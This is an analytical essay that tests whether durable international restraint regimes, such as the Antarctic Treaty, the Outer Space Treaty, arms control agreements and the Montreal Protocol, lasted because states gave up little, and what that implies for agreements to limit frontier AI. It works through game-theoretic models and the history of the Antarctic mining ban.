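# Did durable international restraint last because little was given up? Past agreements and frontier AI

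## The claim and what it would take to test it

A restraint regime is an international agreement, together with the practices around it, under which states refrain from something they could do. Some have broken down, but others have lasted for decades, and people now cite the lasting ones in arguments about whether governments could agree to limit frontier AI. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training of more capable ones.

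Three of the long-lived regimes are standard examples. The Antarctic Treaty, opened for signature in December 1959, bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Its parties may inspect anywhere at any time, as Musto recounts in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 repeats much of that wording and bars states from stationing nuclear weapons in space, building military bases on the Moon or claiming territory in space. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that were thinning the ozone layer. Every UN member has since ratified it, and industry has moved to other chemicals.

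All three have served as models for AI. Verity Harding, then a researcher at DeepMind, argued that the space agreement offers a roadmap, according to Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international body to oversee advanced AI, draws on the switch away from CFCs. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks for lessons in several security agreements, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states the assumption behind such comparisons, that arms control has worked and will continue to work, but concedes that it may be wrong.

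Past agreements that lasted may be poor evidence about frontier AI because they were easy to keep. On this view, states kept their weapons out of Antarctica and off the Moon because they had little use for weapons there, and they gave up CFCs because other chemicals could replace them. Restraint on frontier AI would be hard if the technology is anything like the "glittering prize" that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

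Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that restraining a technology is easy when something else works about as well for nearly the same price, so the history of nuclear power proves little. The "true test" is a technology with no replacement, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to prevent it. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail where it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Dasdan (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions, including strategic value and the availability of substitutes. He rates AI the worst prospect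 for agreement on all eight, but the ratings are his own judgments, and the paper is a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance. One rating also conflicts with Barnett and colleagues' argument, which depends on nuclear weapons having no substitute, because Dasdan counts conventional arms as one.

A similar but older claim exists in strategic studies. Gray argued in *House of cards* that arms control has never worked and cannot work. Sibylle Bauer summarizes his "arms control paradox" as the view that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Gray was concerned with how badly states want to fight each other rather than how much they want a particular weapon, but his argument implies much the same about the historical record, that the agreements that succeed are the ones that mattered least.

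### Terms

Suppose the households on a street agree to stop burning garden waste. Burning would save one household $40 a year in trips to the dump. The city's collection service, which the agreement allows, saves it $30. The collection service is the *substitute*, a permitted way to get most of what the forbidden activity would have given. The household's *forgone value* is $10, which is what it expects to gain from the forbidden activity minus what it gets from the best permitted substitute. No longer breathing smoke from the other gardens is worth $25 to the household. This is its *avoided harm*, the harm a party escapes because the others refrain too.

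A household that lights a fire while still in the agreement, openly or secretly, commits *defection*. One that gives the required month's notice and then starts burning has made a *withdrawal*. Suppose somebody now proposes that the street give up cars, and points to the bonfire agreement as proof that these neighbors can keep a bargain. That person is using the agreement as a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which one estimates how a new case will go, though this set has only one member. A neighbor who replies that nobody much missed the bonfires is making the same kind of claim as the one about Antarctica, space and CFCs.

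Forgone value and avoided harm need separate accounts because otherwise the claim becomes a truism, that states keep agreements that leave them better off on balance. The more interesting claim is that states keep only agreements that require a small sacrifice. This could be false, since a state might give up a great deal to escape something worse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks something like this happened with nuclear weapons, because governments that regarded nuclear war as an unacceptable danger agreed to international inspections they would otherwise have found expensive and intrusive. But avoided harm gives a party no reason to comply if the others will refrain whatever it does, just as the household on the street would do best by burning its leaves while everyone else abstained.

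The line between defection and withdrawal is legal, and it is sometimes blurred. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the others. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party generally may not leave unless the drafters intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Finke notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if it cites extraordinary events, yet the UN does not recognize North Korea's departure as legitimate. A test of the claim should count both defection and withdrawal, because a regime that everyone lawfully leaves has not lasted. If nobody uses a right of exit, that suggests the parties still prefer to stay, but the reason could be either that they give up little or that they avoid a lot of harm.

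### Value as the parties saw it

The claim cannot be tested if how much a state gave up is inferred from whether the regime lasted. By that reasoning, whatever was forbidden must have been worth little if the regime held and irresistible if it collapsed. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, accuses Mechanize of reasoning this way. He argues that its position is unfalsifiable because any technology that people could have developed but did not is classed as unimportant after the fact.

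The charge is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, and answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to yield a competitive advantage. That answer does not depend on the outcome, since anyone could have predicted that clones would take as long to grow up as other people. Nuclear power is a harder case for them. They treat giving it up as a small sacrifice, because coal, oil and gas were available. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from the research group AI Impacts, treats it as a large one, because countries that blocked nuclear plants sometimes lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. (The group's case table, in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives a lower figure of one to ten billion dollars a year.) So the same episode supports either side, depending on how good a substitute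 one takes coal to be.

Hindsight also distorts the record of weapons that were never built. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, surveys dozens of abandoned projects, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. He argues that people remember failures of arms control but tend to overlook weapons that nobody built. When historians do find one, they easily assume that it could never have worked and that the government knew this. Maas grants that some projects did end because they seemed unviable or because of their cost, but others ended because of infighting, diplomacy or genuine worry about the risks.

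The remedy is to use evidence from the time, such as what officials wrote, feared and spent. That evidence can be mixed. Musto shows that the United States pushed for the Antarctic Treaty partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would put nuclear weapons on the continent, so at least one government could imagine a military use for it. But the same administration was comfortable with the terms because Antarctica was so remote that they seemed unlikely to affect disarmament talks elsewhere. Military use was also only part of what was at stake. According to Race, in *Policies for Scientific Exploration and Environmental Protection*, people have seen potentially extensive and valuable resources in both Antarctica and space.

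A fair test, however, needs at least two estimates of the value given up, one at signing and one after circumstances have changed. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* quotes President Nixon in 1969 praising the Antarctic and space treaties as ways to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". States that sign this early give up an option whose value nobody knows yet. Technology and prices then change, and each party can decide again whether to stay.

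It also matters whose gain is counted. In its review of restraint over geoengineering, nuclear power and deliberate-infection vaccine trials, AI Impacts estimates the total value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but cannot say whether the temptation facing any one decision-maker was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. The group considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. The parties to a treaty are states, and a state is hardly tempted by a benefit spread thinly over the world.

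### Three versions of the claim

"It lasted because little was given up" can mean three things.

Under the *necessity version*, the most ambitious one, a restraint regime lasts only if its forgone value is low. A single lasting regime that gave up a lot of value would refute it. Barnett and colleagues come close to this version, although they allow that governments may delay a technology or regulate its use. Because of that concession, the length of time that counts as lasting needs to be set in advance. Otherwise a defender can describe any success as a delay that has not ended yet. A few decades seems a reasonable bar, because the standard examples have lasted about that long.

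According to the *sufficiency version*, a regime will hold if states give up little, with or without inspectors, payments or threats. A case where states gave up little but still broke or abandoned the regime would refute this version.

In the more modest *contributory version*, low forgone value is one cause among several, and it improves a regime's chances of lasting. No single case could disprove this. Testing it requires comparing regimes that differ in forgone value but are otherwise alike, and with so few cases the comparison will be rough.

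These versions have different implications for AI. The prediction that states will fail to restrain frontier AI needs the necessity version, plus the premise that restraint would mean giving up a lot. The sufficiency version yields no prediction about AI, because it covers only cases where little is given up. It does support the complaint about evidence. If giving up little was enough to keep Antarctica demilitarized, the inspections there may have contributed nothing, and nobody can infer from Antarctica that inspections would hold back AI. So it is consistent to dismiss the famous treaties as precedents and still think that a limit on AI could last. On the contributory version, the treaties are still evidence about AI, but they carry less weight.

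The discount grows if there is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because states choose which agreements to write and join. Governments may not draft the treaties they expect to break. The record would then consist mostly of agreements with little *depth of cooperation*. Political scientists use this term for how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

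### Rival explanations

Low forgone value has at least five competitors as an explanation of why regimes last.

Verification could hold a regime together by letting parties check that the others are keeping the rule, which removes the fear of secret cheating. Mutual deterrence could do it if each state expects that its own breach would end the others' restraint. Richer parties could compensate those for whom refraining is expensive, either with money or with technology that makes it cheaper. A strong state might enforce the rule on the rest by sanctions or force. Governments may also refrain because they, or the people they answer to, think the activity is wrong. AI Impacts gives most weight to such norms in its own cases, though one of them, geoengineering, involved no treaty. Climate scientists and activists effectively stopped research on it, even though the group estimates that it could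 bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion.

Several of these causes can operate in one regime, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them made restraint last. The Antarctic Treaty had unrestricted inspection and perhaps low stakes, so its survival doesn't show which of the two mattered. Comparing it with the Outer Space Treaty helps a little. Musto describes how the United States wanted equally free inspection in space, but the Soviet Union insisted on reciprocal visits with prior approval and prevailed. Both treaties have lasted, which is some reason to doubt that Antarctic-style inspection was essential, at least for things the parties wanted no more than they wanted bases on the Moon.

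### Four tests

The cases can put the claim under pressure at four points.

If a regime lasted because little was given up, it should weaken as what it forbids becomes more valuable. Antarctic mining is an early case. States negotiated a convention on minerals in the 1980s, but it collapsed and a protocol that bans mining took its place, according to The Strategist's *The Moon's Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica*. *Cold War Treaties in a New World*, however, forecasts in its subtitle the "inevitable end" of both the Antarctic and the space systems.

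The necessity version of the claim depends on whether costly restraint has ever lasted, and the dispute centers on nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues emphasize the countries that built them. Maas emphasizes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. A case counts against the necessity version only if a state wanted the weapon, had no good substitute, and gave it up for a long time. Programs abandoned because they were going badly do not count.

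The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program while it was a party to the treaty banning such weapons. If these weapons are unreliable and of limited strategic value, as Dasdan maintains, then the Soviet Union broke the treaty even though complying would have meant giving up little. That would refute the sufficiency version of the claim, which holds that giving up little is enough to make restraint last. Its defenders can reply that Soviet planners valued the weapons more highly than Dasdan does, but they would need Soviet evidence for that, and the program's existence cannot serve as that evidence.

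A test of the claim has to establish whether the substitute existed before the agreement or resulted from it. When the 1971 treaty banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, a substitute already existed. Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* reported that the treaty forbade fixed installations but did not restrict missile-carrying submarines. Drago offers renewable energy as the opposite case, in which subsidies and investment made an uncompetitive alternative competitive. Where a treaty prompted the search for a substitute, its parties accepted a larger loss at signing than they eventually bore. A low forgone value measured years later is then a result of the restraint and cannot explain what made it possible.

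## Why undemanding agreements are easy to keep

States keep most of the treaties they sign, with little threat of punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that this record proves less than it seems to. They were answering what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars who treat a broken rule as a problem to manage rather than an offense to punish. Two leading members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argue that a state that fails to comply has usually misread a vague text, lacks the means to carry it out, or faces social and economic changes beyond its control. They recommend consultation, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They consider sanctions mostly irrelevant and think retaliation may start a feud that does more damage than the original breach.

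If that is right, a treaty restricting something states very much want to do should last about as well as the Antarctic Treaty. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think a selection effect explains much of it. They illustrate this with a story about a school board member who has cut the music budget, so that her district's orchestras rehearse 75 percent less. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras choose their own programs, and hers may have switched to easier pieces, from Mahler to Haydn. States also choose their treaties, so high compliance could mean that they will keep any treaty, or only that they write ones that are easy to keep.

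Telling these apart requires knowing the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the treaty with the situation at signing or with the earlier trend, but admit that both comparisons are crude. Depth also differs from forgone value. A treaty that made every country switch from one kind of paint to another would be deep, but if the new paint cost the same and worked as well, countries would give up little.

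### Deeper cuts need longer punishments

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to connect an agreement's depth with its enforcement. Each of two countries gains from taxing the other's goods, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both taxed less. Without an agreement, each charges a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same proportion. If one country cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for some number of periods. The treaty survives only if the cheating country loses at least as much from this punishment as it gained by cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95, a benefit one period away is worth 95 percent of the same benefit now.

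In this model, a treaty with weak enforcement can last if it is shallow. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need the threat of longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to punish forever supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the example, but the general relationship holds as long as each side would gain by cheating while the other complied.

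Punishment also has to be believable. The Chayeses doubted that states would retaliate, since they may need the offender's help later. NIPP (2026), a US defense think tank much more hostile to arms control, similarly argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on other countries' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If both are right and states will not punish violations, the tariff model implies that they can keep only shallow agreements, which is a more pessimistic conclusion than either intended.

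The early nuclear agreements fit this account well. In 1972, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of land-based missile launchers while the United States was building none. It let the Soviet Union finish those under construction and let both sides add submarine missiles. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles with multiple warheads between signing and 1985. Downs and colleagues calculate that total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles that bombers could carry, could grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides already planned.

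Two later agreements fit this explanation less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements with little enforcement "clearly do" exist, but they argue that these two may be shallower than they look, because their depth is measured against the behavior of a Soviet system that no longer existed when the paper was written. Nobody, they say, would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's conduct during World War II with its conduct afterward. This argument is stronger for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years before.

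Trade provides better evidence because the same regime became more demanding over time. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had used the agreement's sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also gave the new World Trade Organization a procedure that authorizes retaliation unless every member objects.

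Oil tankers show that costly restraint can hold when the penalty is large enough. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged oil at three to thirty or more times the legal limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. This counts against the claim that restraint lasts only when little is given up, although shipowners rather than governments bore most of the cost.

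Downs and colleagues write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If they are right, a regime's strength depends partly on whether the forbidden activity is becoming more or less attractive, as the low-value explanation predicts.

### Do treaties change behavior or attract the well behaved?

Researchers have tried to measure the selection effect directly, most thoroughly for a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of the Fund's treaty, a government promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Each member decides when to accept this obligation and cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

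von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, doubts that the promise deserves the credit. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent about four years *before* signature. Some of this is by design, since the IMF encourages members to sign once they have removed their restrictions. von Stein then adjusts for causes that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concludes that the legal promise itself does little.

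Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can do both. A government that expects consequences for violating a treaty will bring its policies into line before signing, so early compliance may itself be an effect of the treaty. They also dispute von Stein's statistics. By their account, she reduced the estimated effect from 27 points to 13, but most of the reduction came from modeling choices other than her correction for selection, such as how she treated the time since a country's last restriction. When they reran her model without that correction, the effect for countries with very recent restrictions rose only from about 10 points to 14. They also got results close to the original ones when they matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed.

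Selection is real, but it may not explain the whole record. The lasting treaties may also have changed what states did. It is uncertain how far this applies to weapons. Governments accept Article VIII partly to reassure investors, who can withdraw their money if a government breaks its promise. A government with a secret weapons program faces no such penalty until somebody discovers the program.

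### Who joins, and who stays out

International law does not require a state to sign a treaty it dislikes. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) argues that the debate between the Chayeses and Downs and colleagues neglects the problem of states refusing to join, or confuses it with cheating. He asks when a treaty is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and comply without an outside authority to compel it.

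In Barrett's model, *N* identical countries each choose whether to restrain themselves. If *z* of them do, the payoffs are:

- for a country that does not restrain itself, *bz*
- for a country that does, *dz* − *c*

Here *c* is the cost of restraint. Each country's restraint brings a benefit of *d* to every country that restrains itself and *b* to every country that does not. The model assumes that *c* > *d* ≥ *b* > 0. Since *c* is larger than *d*, a country that restrained itself alone would lose more than it gained, so without a treaty no country does. Barrett also assumes that the total payoff rises with every country that restrains itself, which makes universal restraint the best outcome for the group.

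The simplest case is *b* = *d*, where everyone benefits equally from each country's restraint. Suppose *k* countries sign, always keep their promises, and decide together what the treaty requires. Each gets *dk* − *c* if they all restrain themselves and nothing if none of them do. Restraint therefore leaves them better off only if *k* is greater than *c*/*d*.

The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. If one member leaves a treaty of that size, the rest no longer gain from restraint and stop, so the leaver loses its own gain too. An outsider has no reason to join, because it would pay *c* to add only *d* to its own benefit. If the treaty were any larger, a member could leave without causing the others to stop, and it would save *c* − *d* by doing so. (When *c*/*d* is itself a whole number, a group of exactly that size breaks even, so countries may as well restrain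 themselves as not. Barrett's rule then requires one more member.)

Take 100 countries, with *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and compare expensive with cheap restraint.

| | Restraint costs 99.5 | Restraint costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that join | 100 | 3 |
| Gain to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain to each outsider | no outsiders | 3 |
| Gain to each country if all joined | 0.5 | 97.5 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 100% | 3% |

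When restraint costs 99.5, the treaty is barely worth having, and it would collapse if any country left. Every country knows this, so all of them stay. When restraint costs 2.5, the other 99 countries would keep to the treaty if one left, so each has a good reason to leave. Barrett concludes that a treaty among all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

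The result still holds if countries interact repeatedly and can punish one another. A threat to end cooperation forever would deter cheating if countries believed it, but after a breach they would all do better to forgive and start again. Barrett therefore considers a milder punishment, in which the others stop restraining themselves until the offender has made amends by restraining itself alone. Each of the others gets *b* while the offender does this, and would get *dN* − *c* by forgiving it at once, so the threat is believable only if *b* is at least as large as *dN* − *c*. In the case above where *c* is small, punishing would bring each of them 1 and forgiving would bring 97.5, so nobody would punish.

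Barrett's result concerns small joint gains, which can occur even when countries give up a great deal. It therefore does not show that restraint lasts only when little is given up. In the example with universal membership, each country gives up 99.5 in value and avoids 100 in harm. The other countries' restraint prevents 99 of that harm, one unit per country, and its own restraint prevents the remaining unit. Under the necessity version of the claim, such an agreement could not last. The sufficiency version also fails, since the treaty that requires countries to give up little attracts only three members.

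If *c* were below *d*, each country would gain by restraining itself whatever the others did, and a treaty would add nothing. The model excludes this case, but Barrett thinks it describes the industrial countries' position on CFCs. Restraint of this kind lasts because states want it anyway. A treaty that records it doesn't show whether they could restrain themselves against their own interests.

Even the link between high cost and wide membership depends on the model. In another study by Barrett, published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, countries choose how much to restrain themselves, and each further unit of restraint is worth less than the last. In one case with 100 countries, at most 67 could sustain full cooperation when restraint costs 0.99 per unit. At 0.65 the limit rises to 102, so all 100 could take part. Here lower cost does go with wider membership, as the low-value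 explanation would suggest. But the treaty also adds less, because countries acting separately would supply about 35 units of restraint at the lower cost, compared with only one at the higher cost, when the ideal is about 99 in both cases. The joint gain from the treaty falls by more than half.

Small groups can do better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of the same study, describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911. Hunters had nearly wiped out the seals, largely by killing them at sea. Russia, Japan, the United States, and Britain on behalf of Canada agreed to ban hunting at sea. This left the harvest to Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, and they shared their catch with Canada and Japan. If a party broke the rules and the others could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice to end the whole treaty. That threat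 was credible because there were only four parties and all of them would lose from a return to open hunting. The treaty produced a large gain, but sharing the catch also reduced what Canada and Japan gave up.

Barrett's model leaves out such payments and treats all countries as identical. He notes that linking an agreement to trade sanctions could sustain more cooperation than his model allows. So the theorem is best taken as a warning about worldwide treaties that rely only on the threat to stop cooperating.

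### Inspection and secrecy

Barrett assumes that every country can see who is restraining itself, but for weapons this is often false. Two rivals could save the cost of arming by agreeing to whatever settlement their arms would have produced. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are rare because inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal other military secrets. A state might learn enough from inspecting a rival's base to attack it.

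Coe and Vaynman model one state that could arm in secret and another that could respond with war or its own arms buildup. A deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. They show that if inspection revealed only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The inspecting state would notice any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. The deal would leave it no worse off militarily, and both sides would save the cost of arming in the meantime.

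That contradicts the necessity version of the claim, but it depends on the model's assumption that the two states are dividing a fixed stake. A new weapon changes each state's share without adding to the total, so neither would be worse off if both gave it up. This assumption does not fit a technology that also makes its owner richer. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want arms control to limit valuable civilian ones.

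The value of what a state gives up also matters because, in the model, the necessary amount of inspection rises with the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state skilled in nuclear technology. Limiting it to a hundred nuclear weapons would take less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when it already has a hundred. Modest stakes therefore make an agreement easier by allowing lighter inspection, even if they are not essential. This is close to the contributory version.

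The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly strong. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to US efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam personally. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown the French how little Britain had to defend them with. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964. SALT succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile launchers.

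The two rounds of INF negotiations covered the same missiles but involved different inspection proposals. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. An agreement followed in 1987. But the Soviet leadership had also changed between the rounds, so better inspection may not have been the only cause. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of enforcement matter. Vaynman has since given more weight to politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), her book argues that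 uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 percent have no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and does not measure how well states kept the agreements. Its main finding is consistent with both theories, since states may have skipped inspection either because the agreements required little or because they feared what inspectors would see.

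### Weighing a weapon's value against its horror

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) combines several of these causes in a two-part test. An agreement is *desirable* to states if a weapon's military value is low compared with its "perceived horribleness", which covers the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of instability. It is *feasible* if the rule is clear, states can follow it and check that others do, and few states need to agree. Military value matters most, and many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective.

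Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless reject the view that states never ban a useful weapon. Poison gas is useful because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, aim and notice what is around them. Most states have still given up using it, partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because they expect the enemy to reply in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with it. Bashar al-Assad used it against Syrians who could not retaliate. In both cases, restraint depended on the other side's ability to respond with gas.

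The ban on blinding lasers, which the draft treaty on superintelligence cites as a precedent, required less sacrifice. Scharre and Lamberth point out that armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. These incapacitate an enemy in much the same way, so they are a good substitute.

High military value does not explain every failure that Scharre and Lamberth describe, either. Early twentieth-century rules allowed submarines and bombers but restricted their targets, and those limits were hard to observe in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth think that outright bans might have done better. Complicated rules worked for the United States and the Soviet Union, but those agreements had only two parties and governed what they built and deployed in peacetime.

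The test is more useful for explaining the past than for predicting the future, because it doesn't quantify value or horror, and states' sense of horror is not always consistent. Many countries, for example, let their police use expanding bullets but forbid their soldiers to. When a ban fails, people can always say afterward that the weapon was too valuable, which is the circular reasoning Drago objects to. The same doubt applies to Scharre and Lamberth's judgment that the bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the Moon succeeded only because the rule was clear and the military value was low.

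## The Antarctic Treaty and the mining ban

Twelve governments, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Argentina and Chile, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It took effect in June 1961 and had 58 parties by April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. It applies south of 60 degrees south, including the ice shelves. The treaty leaves states' rights on the high seas in that area unchanged, which later mattered for fishing.

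The treaty bans military bases and exercises, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. A government may still send soldiers and military equipment for research or other peaceful work, but it must tell the other parties in advance.

States that do substantial research in Antarctica become *consultative parties*, which make decisions by consensus. There are now 29 of them. Under Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty*, only they may carry out inspections, which can include flights over any part of the continent. They still use this right. In January 2026 the United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued after the parties' annual meeting in Hiroshima.

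Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and Britain's claim overlaps with those of Argentina and Chile. Other countries recognize none of the claims, while the United States and Russia reserve the right to make their own. Article IV of the treaty, reproduced in Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, leaves the dispute unsettled and protects all of these positions. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

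### What the signatories gave up in 1959

The United States gave up little by accepting the military clauses. On Musto's evidence, Antarctica was so remote that using it militarily had little value, and the clauses guarded against the chance of Soviet nuclear weapons there. These are American views, though, and a claimant such as Argentina or Britain probably cared more about territory than about missiles.

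The preamble, as given in NTI's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), sets the aim that Antarctica should not become "the scene or object of international discord". The worry was realistic because in 1952 Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, on the peninsula that both countries claim. Without a treaty, countries had reason to build stations to support their own claims or undermine those of their rivals.

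The Antarctic Treaty has no clause on minerals. Nobody was mining in Antarctica when the treaty was signed in 1959, and a rule about mining would have raised the question of who owned the land, which Article IV postpones.

### From oil prospects to a ban

Interest in Antarctic oil grew in the 1970s. The research ship *Glomar Challenger* found traces of natural gas while drilling in the Ross Sea in 1973, and the oil crisis began later that year. In 1977 the consultative parties agreed to hold off on exploration and mining while they worked out rules.

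After six years of formal negotiation, the Antarctic Treaty parties concluded the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA) in Wellington in June 1988. It would have permitted carefully regulated mining. According to its preamble, any mining regime had to be acceptable to the states that claim territory, those that reject all claims and those that reserve the right to make one. The convention also could not take effect unless every claimant joined.

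In 1989 Australia and France, both claimants, decided not to join the minerals convention, which was enough to stop it. They pressed for a mining ban instead. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* describes this as a rapid change in thinking. In 1991 the parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection, or Madrid Protocol. Its Article 7, as quoted in the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The Protocol took effect in January 1998.

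Low value does not explain this reversal by itself. Governments that had drafted rules for mining in 1988 banned it three years later. The geology had not changed, but public concern about oil spills had grown. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, two months before Australia announced its refusal. Low value does help explain how governments could change their minds so quickly. Oil prices had collapsed in 1986, and no company had a mine in Antarctica.

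The United States was the most reluctant to give up the minerals for good. *Helsinki Explained* (2023), from the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, recounts that American negotiators refused to sign without a withdrawal clause. Their chief delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said that future generations deserved the right to decide. A House committee explained in 1992 that the government would accept an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, in case the country later needed Antarctic minerals. So at least one party thought in 1991 that the minerals might become valuable, and it bargained to keep the option of mining them.

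### What can change in 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The procedure for amending the ban changes that year, fifty years after the Protocol took effect.

Until then, the consultative parties can lift the ban only by unanimous agreement. Even that would not be enough without binding rules on mining already in force, as the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013) point out. From 2048, any consultative party may call a review conference. The text in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* then requires two rounds of consent:

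- To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of the parties, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties when the Protocol was adopted. There were 26 of these, so at least 20 must agree.
- To bring the amendment into force, three quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.

The ban would also continue until binding rules on mining were in force. Any of the 26, which include the United States, Russia and China, could therefore block the change. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a campaign group, considers a change in 2048 very unlikely for this reason (*Introducing the Protocol*).

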